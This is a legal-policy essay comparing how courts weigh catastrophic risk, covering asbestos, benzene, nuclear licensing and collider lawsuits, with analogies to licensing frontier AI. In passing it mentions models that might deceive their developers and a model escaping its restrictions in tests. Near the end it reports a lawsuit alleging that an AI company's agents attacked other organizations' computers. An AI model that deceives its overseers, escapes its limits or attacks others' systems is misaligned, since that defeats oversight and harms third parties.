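The judges let part of the ban stand, allowing EPA to prohibit asbestos products that companies had already stopped making and those that nobody had invented yet. They did not fault EPA for being unable to work out the costs and benefits of unknown products. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists flooring felt, rollboard, some kinds of paper and all new uses of asbestos as still banned after the decision. An AI regulator might likewise find it easier to restrict a kind of system before anyone sells it.

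After the ruling, EPA never again tried to use its original TSCA powers to ban a chemical already in use, according to Rothschild (2024). Some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the statute's requirement for a cost-benefit analysis.

Congress amended TSCA in 2016. EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, though it must still consider cost when choosing a restriction. Congress also removed the words "least burdensome", and EPA must now restrict a chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk.

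In 2024 EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported. The main users were chemical plants, which needed it for gaskets and to make chlorine. *Asbestos at the Fifth Circuit* (Gelman, 2026) describes a phase-out of five to twelve years for the chlorine plants. The rule also set an exposure limit about 20 times stricter than the existing workplace limit.

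Industry groups challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit. They argued that EPA itself had found the new exposure limit achievable and sufficient to remove the unreasonable risk, so a ban went further than necessary. EPA replied that the respirators workers would rely on often fail in practice, partly because people wear them inconsistently in the heat. The parties were thus still disputing whether milder measures would suffice, even though the law no longer required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" one. A union and public health groups also sued, arguing that the rule was too weak.

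On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) for lack of standing, without deciding who was right. The industry groups had written almost nothing in their opening brief about which of their members the rule injured, or how. Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026) calls the rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. Standing rules often block people who object to a risky technology, but here they protected a restriction because companies were among those asking the court to change the rule.

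The ban might have failed if the judges had considered it. Two months earlier, another panel of the Fifth Circuit had thrown out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule had banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and put strict controls on the rest, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The panel found that EPA's risk assessment lacked substantial evidence and did not use the best available science. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) concludes that EPA cannot dismiss information in its record without a robust justification. The 2016 changes made a ban easier to justify on cost, but EPA still needs strong evidence of the risk.

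### How large a risk must be

The Supreme Court had considered the size of a risk in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the workplace limit for benzene, a chemical that can cause leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless the industry proved otherwise. The justices set the new limit aside without a majority opinion.

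Four of the five justices who ruled against OSHA wrote that an agency must first show a "significant" risk. They said a one in a billion chance of dying from cancer after a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor with 2 percent benzene had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider that significant and act on it.

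This opinion required OSHA to show that long-term exposure at the old limit was "at least more likely than not" to pose a significant risk. It did not require proof that any given worker would probably get cancer, and it let agencies make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. A court that followed it would have no reason to ignore a well-supported 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

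The Fifth Circuit's test for an unreasonable risk in the asbestos case even involved multiplication. Quoting an earlier decision, the judges said that an agency may regulate if the severity of an injury, "factored by the likelihood of the injury", offsets the harm that the regulation causes. In symbols, the agency may act if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the injury, *L* is its severity and *C* is the cost of the regulation. By this test, an agency could ban the deployment in the earlier example, which had a 1 percent chance of a loss of 1,000 and benefits worth only 5.

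The agency would still need evidence for *p*. Scientists can study how often workers who breathe benzene develop leukemia, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. If the evidence only places *p* between 0.01 and 5 percent, the expected loss is anywhere from 0.1 to 50, and the formula does not settle whether the ban is reasonable. Requiring a significant risk has a similar effect to the EU's refusal to accept a "purely hypothetical" risk. But the Benzene opinion required OSHA to prove the danger, while EU pesticide law requires the producer to show that its product meets the safety criteria.

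### Which costs and benefits count

*Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), a Supreme Court case, concerned mercury and other hazardous pollution from power plants. The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate these emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", and EPA decided it could make this finding without considering cost. The Court held, by five votes to four, that EPA had to consider cost. The majority thought it irrational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits, but it let EPA decide how to account for cost and did not require a formal calculation for every advantage and disadvantage.

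EPA estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only some of the benefits of reducing hazardous pollutants, which it estimated at $4 million to $6 million a year, so the cost was at least 1,600 times the quantified benefits. But the same equipment would also reduce soot and other pollution, which raised the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion, roughly four to nine times the cost. The justices did not decide whether EPA could count these additional benefits.

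A dispute over AI could depend on the same choice. A rule aimed at catastrophic misuse might also prevent a lot of ordinary fraud, which is easier to measure. If a court let the agency count the prevented fraud as a benefit, it might uphold the rule without anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### When an agency removes a safety rule

Judicial review can also protect safety. In the 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people who don't buckle up. The agency dropped the requirement in 1981, before the rule took effect. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all new cars, and the agency thought many owners would detach them. It therefore doubted the safety benefits would justify a cost of about $1 billion.

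In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a case brought by insurance companies, the Supreme Court held that this decision was arbitrary and capricious. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not considered doing so. A majority also found that the agency had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. The agency was uncertain how many people would use the belts, but the Court held that it could not justify removing the rule just by pointing to that uncertainty.

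The carmakers had argued that the Court should treat the removal of a rule as leniently as a refusal to make one. The justices instead applied the same standard as for making a rule. If an agency restricted an AI system and later lifted the restriction, opponents with standing could demand an explanation that took account of the evidence behind the restriction.

Presidential orders are harder to challenge in this way. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the statute that contains the arbitrary and capricious standard. A company or an opponent would usually have to wait for an agency to carry out an order on AI, then challenge the agency's action.

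In all of these cases, courts reviewed a regulator's action. EPA had to compare its ban with milder measures and count the deaths that substitutes might cause, but the companies selling asbestos did not have to show the Fifth Circuit that their products' benefits justified the deaths they caused. If a company deploys an AI model that no agency has restricted or licensed, a court has no rule or license to review. People who consider the model dangerous can petition an agency to restrict it and sue if the agency refuses, but courts review such refusals much more leniently than they reviewed the asbestos ban.

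## Licensing nuclear reactors in Germany and the United States

A nuclear reactor needs a license before it can run, and the applicant has to show that it is safe enough. With asbestos, the burden fell on EPA, which had to justify banning a product that companies had already sold for decades. Like capable AI, a reactor offers large benefits and carries a small chance of a disaster that would hurt people who never chose the risk. Courts in Germany and the United States let reactors go ahead despite that chance. But US law also sets a minimum level of safety that a plant's benefits cannot lower, and the approval claim includes no such minimum.

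### A farmer against a fast breeder

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces more plutonium than it uses. Plutonium is a useful fuel, but it is also highly toxic and used in nuclear weapons. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to stop the project. He lost at first, but the appeal court thought the dangers were so great that parliament should have written more specific rules for such reactors. It referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

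The statute allowed a license only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology. Meeting that standard could not guarantee that a catastrophe would never happen. The appeal court thought parliament should have stated openly that it accepted the risk.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the statute. It reasoned that a law demanding absolute certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any licensing of technology. Authorities therefore had to rely on practical reason. Uncertainties beyond its limits were inescapable, and all citizens had to bear them. This reasoning left little room for the near-absolute safety that an administrative court in Freiburg had earlier demanded of another planned reactor.

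The statute was still demanding. It tolerated a residual risk but no residual damage, and the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible. It also had to be lower "as the type and consequences of harm become more serious". The judges gave no formula, but the simplest version would be

*p* = *k* / *L*,

where *p* is the highest acceptable probability, *L* is the harm and *k* is a constant. If an authority accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, it would accept only a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 10,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 a year in both cases.

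A court that counted only harms that are more likely than not would not act this way. The German legal scholar Marburger (1981) similarly writes that even a remote possibility of damage can count as a danger in exceptional cases. But a risk beyond the limits of practical reason gets no weight, so the outcome depends heavily on who sets those limits.

The judges mostly left that to the licensing authority, which they thought better equipped than parliament to assess risks and keep adjusting the safety measures. They also said that courts should not replace the political branches' judgment about whether breeder technology would prove useful or harmful, because no legal criteria existed for deciding this. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a brief against a different nuclear plant, cites a 1985 Federal Administrative Court ruling that built on *Kalkar* and held that judges should not substitute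 their own assessment of scientific disputes for the licensing authority's.

However, a statute's wording can limit the authority's choice of experts. The judges explained that if a law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", officials need only find out what most practitioners think. The nuclear statute set a stricter standard by referring to existing scientific knowledge. If an AI law used the first wording, a regulator could disregard a minority of researchers who feared a catastrophe, but under the second it would have to deal with their evidence.

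### A finished plant that never ran

Builders completed the Kalkar plant in 1985. After the Chernobyl disaster the following year, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia held up the remaining permits, even though the reactor had met the licensing requirements until then, according to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*. The federal government won a dispute with the state over the licensing in the Constitutional Court in 1990, but the plant never operated. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, says that it ended in March 1991 for political reasons, because the state's governing party wanted to abandon nuclear power.

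The 1978 ruling had said that parliament might have to reconsider its policy if new developments called it into question. Germany later decided to give up nuclear power and sped up its exit after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016) largely upheld the faster exit. It held that parliament could act on Fukushima even though the accident had revealed nothing new about the safety of German plants.

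### Safety regardless of cost

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that reactors provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, but the Act does not define the phrase.

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule about backfits, which are changes it requires at plants that already have a license. A backfit had to increase safety substantially, and the extra safety had to justify the cost. Backfits needed for adequate protection were exempt, but the NRC intended to consider cost when deciding whether to raise the standard of adequate protection itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued.

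In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the rule. It held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and must then impose those measures on every plant, despite any "pleas of poverty". The NRC may also demand more than adequate protection, and when deciding whether to do so it may consider cost and even apply a strict cost-benefit test.

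Suppose an accident at a plant would cause $100 billion of damage, the plant has 40 years left to run, and the NRC has decided that adequate protection means an accident risk of at most 1 in 100,000 per year. The owner could make two upgrades, one after the other.

| | First upgrade | Second upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly accident risk before | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Yearly accident risk after | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
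| Expected damage avoided over 40 years | $360 million | $20 million |
| Cost | $500 million | $200 million |
| Can the NRC skip it because of cost? | No | Yes |

Neither upgrade is worth its price. The owner must still make the first or close the plant, but the NRC can decide that the second is too expensive.

An applicant also cannot offer the plant's benefits as a justification defense at this stage. The D.C. Circuit adopted the reasoning of *Maine Yankee*, a 1973 licensing decision in which the NRC's predecessor refused to balance risks against benefits, writing that a plant "is no safer because it is needed".

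Money already spent does not count in the applicant's favor. In a 1961 case, unions warned the U.S. Supreme Court that the regulator would find it hard to refuse an operating license once a company had built an expensive reactor. The justices answered that the company was building at its own risk and might never get the license. Under a similar law, an AI company could not use the billions of dollars it had spent training a model as an argument for a license.

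One of the three judges in the 1987 case, Stephen Williams, refused to join the long discussion of adequate protection because he saw no disagreement between the parties about it. In 1988 the NRC wrote the principle into a new rule, which said that it would not consider cost when defining, redefining or ensuring adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit upheld that rule the next year, according to ELR's case summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*.

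Adequate protection does not mean zero risk, as the D.C. Circuit pointed out by quoting the Benzene case. The NRC also decides how much risk is acceptable. This is the weakness of a minimum that must be set without regard to cost, because a regulator worried about cost can set it low and give only technical reasons. The judges were alert to such evasion and wrote that they suspected the NRC of making the 1985 rule vague on purpose.

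### Waste that would never leak

A reactor license also requires an environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their major decisions. An agency can begin with a short assessment. If the effects may be significant, it must write a full environmental impact statement, which also discusses alternatives. NEPA does not prohibit harmful projects, so an agency can still go ahead once it has properly described the damage.

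Reactors produce waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. In the 1970s the NRC told its licensing boards to assume that this waste would never escape after burial in a permanent underground store. No such store existed, and the United States still has none for waste from commercial reactors. The NRC acknowledged that water might get in and carry radioactive material out. Its staff thought most other threats remote, estimating that a large enough meteor would hit any given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years. The NRC called the evidence that a suitable site could be found "tentative but favorable".

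The D.C. Circuit ruled against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because uncertainty about releases from nuclear waste could never affect a decision to license a plant. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and had deliberately overestimated other releases from the waste to offset its optimism. The Court added that the agency was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

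This supports the approval claim well. The NRC treated an uncertain harm as zero for the purpose of licensing, and the courts deferred to it. However, the justices insisted that agencies take all significant environmental risks into account, and the NRC had studied this one at length before setting it to zero. An agency that had never studied the risk would have been in a much weaker position.

Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, had a different complaint. He thought the NRC should directly confront whether to license any reactors at all given the waste problem, instead of hiding its answer "behind a table of numbers". AI regulators could face the same difficulty if each new model adds only a little to a danger that many models create together. A regulator might find each addition negligible and never consider the total.

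### An attack nobody could put a number on

In December 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric asked to store spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, in up to 140 steel and concrete casks. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, wanted the NRC to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused. It considered an attack too remote from the licensing decision, and said a study would be meaningless because nobody could determine the probability of an attack. It also argued that NEPA does not require worst-case analysis and that a public review is the wrong place for sensitive security matters.

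In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four reasons. The court said the NRC could examine likely weapons, weak points and releases of radiation without calculating the odds of an attack. The agency was already doing similar work in a "top to bottom" security review it had begun after September 11. The judges found it hard to see how the agency could take the threat so seriously in one review and call it speculative in another.

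The National Environmental Policy Act no longer required worst-case analysis, but the regulations did require agencies to consider catastrophic effects of low probability if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture". An AI regulator with a similar duty could not skip a scenario just because its probability was unknown.

The victory did little to stop the storage project. The group's claims under the Atomic Energy Act failed, and the NRC responded to the NEPA ruling with a supplementary assessment. The group then asked for a closed hearing where it could see the secret security information. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected both that request and the group's challenge to the new assessment. By then, the Third Circuit had disagreed with the 2006 ruling. According to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), it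 held that the NRC did not have to consider a terrorist airstrike when it renewed the license of a New Jersey plant.

### More deference after a railroad case

In 2025 the Supreme Court made NEPA cases harder to win. Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railroad, and opponents argued that the review should have covered the oil drilling and refining the railroad would encourage. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that the Court ruled 8–0 that the agency did not have to study those separate projects.

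The majority opinion says courts must give agencies "substantial deference" over the scope and content of a review. It describes NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Even a successful challenger may gain little, because an inadequate review does not always require a court to set the approval aside in the meantime, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. Two lawyers from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which generally opposes heavy regulation, point out in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger.

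It is uncertain how much of the Diablo Canyon ruling still stands. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Supreme Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. A judge might now accept the NRC's opinion that a terrorist attack is too speculative to study. The group could best answer that an attack would hit the casks the NRC was licensing, whereas the drilling in Utah was a separate project.

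NEPA would be poorly suited to challenging AI deployment. It covers only decisions by federal agencies, so it requires no review when a company releases a model without needing a federal permit. It also focuses on the physical environment. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the NRC did not have to study the psychological harm that restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island might do to people living nearby.

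### An order to balance safety against benefits

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the order requires the NRC to revise its regulations with a focus on "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy". It gives the agency 18 months to decide whether a new reactor may be built and operated, and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The order also calls for staff cuts, according to the State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 14300*.

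The NRC finalized its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026. Applicants for commercial licenses can now use test data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The rule gives applicants another way to show that a reactor is safe, but it does not let them offset a danger with economic benefits.

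Larger changes may follow. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July that would rewrite rules for siting, licensing, building and operating reactors. The NRC also proposed a major rewrite of its environmental review rules that month, according to *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* (Patel, 2026).

A president cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act by executive order. If the NRC openly counted economic benefits when defining adequate protection, opponents could cite the D.C. Circuit's 1987 ruling against doing so. A challenge would be harder if the agency concluded on scientific grounds that a lower level of protection was adequate, because under *Baltimore Gas* judges are supposed to defer to the agency on scientific questions. Economic benefits could then affect licensing without appearing in the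 agency's reasons.

### A similar license for AI

Some proposals would require a license for the most capable AI systems. If such a law set a minimum safety standard that applied regardless of cost, the first premise of the approval claim would be false for any system below that standard, because the regulator would not weigh the system's harms against its benefits. A benefit such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not help the system meet the standard.

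Suppose a deployment had benefits worth 50 and a 1 percent chance of a loss of 1,000. A cost-benefit test would approve it, but a regulator whose minimum safety standard allowed at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a loss would refuse the license.

Uncertainty would also count against the company if the law required it to prove that its system was safe. Reactor engineers can trace how pumps and valves might fail and estimate how often. Nobody has a comparably reliable method for assessing a model that might deceive its developers, so a strict regulator might not approve any advanced system.

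Under *Kalkar*, the regulator could still decide that the worst scenarios lie beyond the limits of practical reason and leave everyone to bear them as residual risk. That would be easier to defend for a scenario nobody can describe in detail than for one that has partly happened in tests, such as a model escaping its restrictions. Judges would probably defer to the regulator either way. Licensing without regard to cost therefore removes the bias toward approval from the law itself, but the regulator could bring it back by setting a low safety minimum or taking a narrow view of which dangers are realistic.

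A nuclear regulator can wait until a plant is finished before deciding whether it may run, because a reactor under construction has no chain reaction to lose control of. An AI model, however, can act while its developer is still training and testing it. If an AI law required a license only for public release, a dangerous system could already be running inside the company when the application arrived.

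## Lawsuits to stop particle accelerators

Unlike a nuclear reactor, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had no license that opponents could challenge, so people who feared it would destroy the Earth asked judges in the United States and Europe to stop it. All of them lost, and no court decided whether the research was worth the risk. Their cases are the closest precedents for recent lawsuits that try to halt AI development because it might kill everyone.

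### A lawsuit in Hawaii

The LHC is a 27-kilometer ring of magnets on the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, a European research organization, built it to collide beams of particles at very high energies. In March 2008, before the collider started running, a retired nuclear safety officer named Walter Wagner and a Spanish journalist named Luis Sancho sued CERN and several US agencies in Hawaii.

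*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), decided by the US District Court for the District of Hawaii, describes the plaintiffs' three theories of how a particle accelerator could cause a disaster. A runaway reaction might convert the whole planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. The Earth might fall into a microscopic black hole. Or a hypothetical particle called a magnetic monopole might start a different runaway reaction.

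The US government relied on a review by CERN's own safety group, which had found "no basis for any concerns about the consequences of new particles". The physicists mainly argued that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Critics answered that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the planet, while one made by two beams colliding head-on might be slow enough to stay inside it. The physicists replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap even the fast black holes, and those stars still exist.

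Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the lawsuit without evaluating any of this. Its only possible basis was the US law on environmental review, which covers "major Federal actions". The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor ruled that this was not a major federal action and that she therefore had no jurisdiction, according to NBC News' *Doomsday lawsuit dismissed*. She acknowledged that the scientific debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". She also held that the European precautionary principle, which Wagner and Sancho had cited, was not part of US law.

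The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal for a different reason. It held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Wagner lacked standing because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. Even if it were, a ruling in his favor would have changed nothing, because CERN, not the US government, controlled the collider, and the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. The decision is not binding precedent. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reported that the LHC was by then running at about half its full energy.

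### Germany and Strasbourg

A German woman living in Zurich asked the courts to make her government use whatever influence it had over the collider as a member of CERN. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take her case because she had not coherently explained how the experiments would cause the disaster she feared. The judges considered a general distrust of established physics insufficient. They added that even a harm as large as the destruction of the Earth did not excuse her from showing a conceivable link to the experiments. Otherwise anyone could block research by inventing a terrible enough warning.

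The same court had held in *Kalkar* that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the harm grows. The two rulings are compatible because a very large harm can make a small probability matter, but only once someone has explained how the harm could happen.

Another group of critics, including the German chemist Otto Rössler, applied to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008. They argued that CERN's member states were violating the right to life, and asked for an emergency order before the first beam circulated on September 10. The court refused the order within days and never ruled on the safety evidence.

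### Injuries that have not happened

US federal courts hear some lawsuits about future harm. In 2013 the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". Part of Wagner's problem was that he could not show either. Ashley Tan, an editor at a technology law journal, writes that the US government also denied that Sancho's injury was personal to him, because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him.

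If courts accepted that reasoning, a danger to one village could support a lawsuit but a danger to everyone could not. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in 1973, when it warned that "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody" if courts turned people away just because many others were also hurt. The Ninth Circuit relied on the lack of a credible threat and did not adopt the government's argument.

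Large groups have sometimes been able to sue over small risks by adding up the risk across their members. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The estimated extra risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had nearly 500,000 members, so two or more of them would probably develop cancer. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court refused to rely on the statistical likelihood that some member of a large group would be affected. Mank (2010) expected the decision to have its greatest effect in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more willing to allow such suits. He prefers to ask whether the plaintiff faces a "realistic threat" of harm.

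In any case, counting members would not help a group show that an extinction risk will probably injure one of them. If a pollutant gives each of 500,000 members a separate 1 in 200,000 risk of cancer, the expected number of cancers is 2.5, and at least one member will very likely get sick. If a single disaster has a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among members is also 2.5, but there is a 99.9995 percent chance that none of them die.

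### Stopping something before trial

Wagner and Sancho wanted an injunction, a court order to stop the collider. A court that is asked for one before trial has to act on incomplete evidence. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must show four things:

1. She is likely to win the case.
2. She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
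3. The balance of hardships between the parties favors her.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

The case was about naval sonar exercises off California that could harm whales and dolphins. The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court found too lenient. A plaintiff who can show only a 1 percent chance that the Earth will be destroyed therefore fails the second requirement, even though that harm would be irreparable. The Court also weighed the benefits of the exercises against their risks and held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals, though courts are unusually deferential to the military.

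A judge who multiplied harms by their probabilities might decide differently. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had proposed such a test in a 1986 dispute between two companies. Under his formula, a court should grant the injunction if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d,

where *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*ₚ is her irreparable harm if the court refuses the order, and *H*_d is the defendant's irreparable harm if the court grants it. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of winning and stands to lose 1,000, while the defendant stands to lose 50. The two sides come to 100 and 45, so she gets the order. Under *Winter* she does not, because she will probably lose the case.

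### The price of the Earth

Posner returned to the subject in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, where he estimated whether an accelerator was worth the risk. He used the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an older machine on Long Island. He assumed that it cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, and that it would bring benefits of $250 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a dollar a year for ten years is worth about $8.53 today. Without any risk of disaster, the project's net value is

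8.53 × ($250 million − $130 million) − $600 million = about $424 million.

He then priced human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed that the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year. This adds an expected loss of $60 million a year, enough to make the project a bad investment, but a slightly lower probability would reverse that conclusion.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected loss over ten years | Net value of the project |
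|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $5.1 billion | −$4.7 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $512 million | −$88 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $51 million | +$373 million |

No experiment can distinguish a 1 in 10 million chance of a strangelet from a 1 in 100 million chance. The benefits were also a guess. The $600 trillion figure is low, at about $100,000 for each person then alive, whereas US agencies usually value a life at several million dollars. The calculation is a poor way to decide a real case, but it shows how much a court can miss by treating a remote risk as zero.

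Unlike an accelerator, capable AI could have enormous economic benefits. At the price Posner put on human extinction, a technology worth $1 trillion a year would justify a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1 in 600. A judge using a cost-benefit test would therefore allow much greater risks from AI projects than from physics experiments, unless the judge put a higher price on extinction.

### When the safety analysis is wrong

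A safety report can be mistaken, and the chance of a mistake may be larger than the risk in the report. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg develop this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

A report that gives a tiny probability of disaster usually covers only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is right. Suppose that figure is 1 in a billion, but the reasoning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the reasoning is wrong and disaster follows is then 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times the figure in the report.

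Ord and his colleagues accepted the 1 in 10,000 figure for the LHC for the sake of argument, but they thought it would be very bold to put the chance of a flaw much below 1 in 1,000, because experts had already missed a significant flaw in the safety argument for RHIC. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb made a similar error in 1954. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little to the explosion, which was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

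The 1 in 1,000 figure in the example is the hardest to defend, as Ord and his colleagues acknowledge. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. A single mistake also matters less when several independent arguments support the same conclusion, as the arguments from cosmic rays and dense stars do. Ord and his colleagues concluded that the LHC needed further analysis, not that it was dangerous.

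In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), law professor Eric Johnson also used published error rates to assess the risk from the LHC. One CERN physicist had spoken of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson cited research that found flawed statistical results in about one in ten articles in two elite journals, and suggested a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the LHC assessment contained an error. He argued that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. But the actual risk could be much lower than that limit, and many statistical errors don't affect an article's conclusion.

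It would be difficult to win a lawsuit with this argument alone, because it applies to every safety analysis. The argument is more useful against a company that has already produced a report and wants the judge to treat the report's very small risk estimate as settled.

### Examining the experts

Judges are badly placed to check the physics of black holes. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson called the LHC dispute "the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction" and proposed that judges examine how the experts had reached their conclusions. A judge could ask whether the theory behind the safety argument was secure, whether the work showed signs of error, and whether people had accepted it too readily. A judge could also ask what the experts stood to gain, since CERN's safety group was assessing a machine that CERN had spent billions of dollars building.

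One objection to Johnson's approach is that experts with a stake in the answer can still be right. Almost everyone who understands collider physics also wants colliders to run, so a judge who discounted their evidence would have few qualified people left. Plaintiffs also have motives that could bias their evidence. The approach also conflicts with *Baltimore Gas*, under which US judges should be especially deferential to agencies making scientific predictions.

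The approach looks more practical for AI. Developers test their own models and have billions of dollars at stake, but academics and government institutes can test some of the same models without the same financial stake. A judge could give less weight to a company's safety report if outsiders had no chance to check it. The Dutch court did roughly this in the SyRI case, when it refused to rely on an official validation it could not examine.

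### Lawsuits to halt frontier AI

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviewed 559 US federal court opinions in which AI was central to the dispute. The initial list of policy problems included "Safety and Certification", but the review found no litigation in that category. Only 38 opinions concerned harmful conduct, such as negligence, while 135 concerned intellectual property. The paper concludes that outcomes depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing statutes recognize. A risk that has not yet hurt anyone rarely fits those statutes. However, the study excludes state courts, and its search ended in April 2026, before two lawsuits sought to halt frontier AI.

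Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on September 28 its attorney general asked a state court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. The request cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked other organizations' computers, including Hugging Face's, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The attorney general also uses the company's public warnings against it, arguing that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the defendants had moved the case to federal court, but a judge there sent it back.

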